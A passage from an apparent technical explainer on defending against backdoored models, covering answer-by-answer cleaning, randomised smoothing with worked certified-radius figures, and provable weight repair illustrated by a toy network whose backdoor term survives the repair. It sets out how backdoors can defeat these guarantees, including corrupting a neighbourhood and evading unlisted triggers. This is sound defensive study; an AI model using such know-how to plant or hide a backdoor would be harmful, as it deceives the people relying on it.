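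Cleaning one answer at a time can use far fewer resources than producing a whole clean model, but the defender has to query the suspect model several times for every answer. Either method is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. Neither method needs access to the weights or relies on a cryptographic assumption, but both assume something about the task itself, which the attacker doesn't control.

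That assumption is the obstacle for large language models. A defender can't add a random question to "Is this code safe?" and then subtract the random question's answer, because nobody knows such a rule for correct answers in ordinary language. Randomly rewording the question is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but every version has the same topic, so a backdoor triggered by that topic would affect them all. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every kind of data, and they describe their results as preliminary.

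### Randomised smoothing

Another way to neutralise a backdoor without finding it is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. The noise has standard deviation σ, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer to a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change to the input smaller than

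R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and for p = 0.9 it is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is therefore about 0.64. The proof needs no hardness assumption and holds even for a model that an attacker built.

The radius shrinks quickly as the model's answers become less consistent. With the same noise, it is 0.26 for p = 0.7, 0.06 for p = 0.55 and zero for p = 0.5. A sharp backdoor can bring the radius close to zero by putting the boundary between two answers so close to an input that the noise pushes about half of the copies across it.

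Even a radius of 0.64 is small compared with a typical trigger. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a patch of three by three pixels that changes each of its 27 colour values by 0.5 moves the image by

0.5 · √27 ≈ 2.6

The defender would need a σ of about 2 to cover that distance with p = 0.9, and that much noise would obscure the picture. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) also warn that an attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes than the guarantee covers.

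The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues identifies a worse problem, which is that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. Nearly all the noisy copies then get the attacker's answer, so p is close to 1 and the formula gives a wide guaranteed radius around a wrong answer. The method with the dial avoids this because its queries are spread over all possible inputs.

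### Provable repair of listed inputs

A defender who knows what the right outputs are can also change the weights and prove that the change works. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) defines a patch specification as a list of pairs (X_i, Y_i), where X_i is a region of inputs and Y_i is the set of outputs allowed there. A patch is a change δ to the weights θ such that

f(x; θ + δ) is in Y_i for every x in X_i

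This is stronger than a regression test, because each region can contain infinitely many inputs.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows how to prove a repair over a whole region of inputs for networks built from straight-line pieces, such as those that use max(0, z). Within one piece, if the corners of a region meet the requirement, every point between them does too, so the defender only has to check the region's corners and the places where the pieces meet.

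For example, take a network with one input and three adjustable weights:

f(x) = a·x + c·max(0, x − 1) + d·max(0, x − 3.9)

At the start a = −1, c = 2 and d = 30. The last term is a backdoor, which has no effect until x exceeds 3.9. The specification has one entry: for x from 0.5 to 1.5, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4. The points to check are the two ends and the bend at x = 1:

- At 0.5, −0.8 ≤ 0.5a ≤ −0.4.
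- At 1, −0.8 ≤ a ≤ −0.4.
- At 1.5, −0.8 ≤ 1.5a + 0.5c ≤ −0.4.

The first two conditions together force a to be −0.8. The third then requires c to be between 0.8 and 1.6, and a solver that minimizes the change returns 1.6.

| x | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 (triggers the backdoor) | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Before the repair, the output was within the limits at both ends of the region but not at the bend, so a tester who checked only the ends would have missed the fault. After the repair, the output is provably right for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. But d appears in none of the conditions, so the solver leaves it at 30, and at x = 4 the backdoor still adds 3 to an output that would otherwise be 1.6.

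*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes repairing image classifiers by attaching small extra networks. The repair covers a neighbourhood of each listed image. A verification program calculates an upper limit on how far any wrong class could outscore the right one within that neighbourhood, and training lowers this limit until it proves that no wrong class can win. These proofs need no hardness assumption either, so the 2026 results do not affect them.

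If the trigger is known, a defender could list neighbourhoods of many triggered images, but the proof would cover only those neighbourhoods. Enlarging them would soon bring in images that belong in different classes. Without the trigger, the defender doesn't know which regions to list. For a language model, the specification would have to cover about 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers and state which outputs are acceptable after each one.

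The proof also applies only to the exact weights that the solver produced. Suppose someone quantises the small network above by rounding its weights to multiples of 0.3. The weight a = −0.8 becomes −0.9, so the output at x = 1 also becomes −0.9, which is outside the range that the repair guaranteed.
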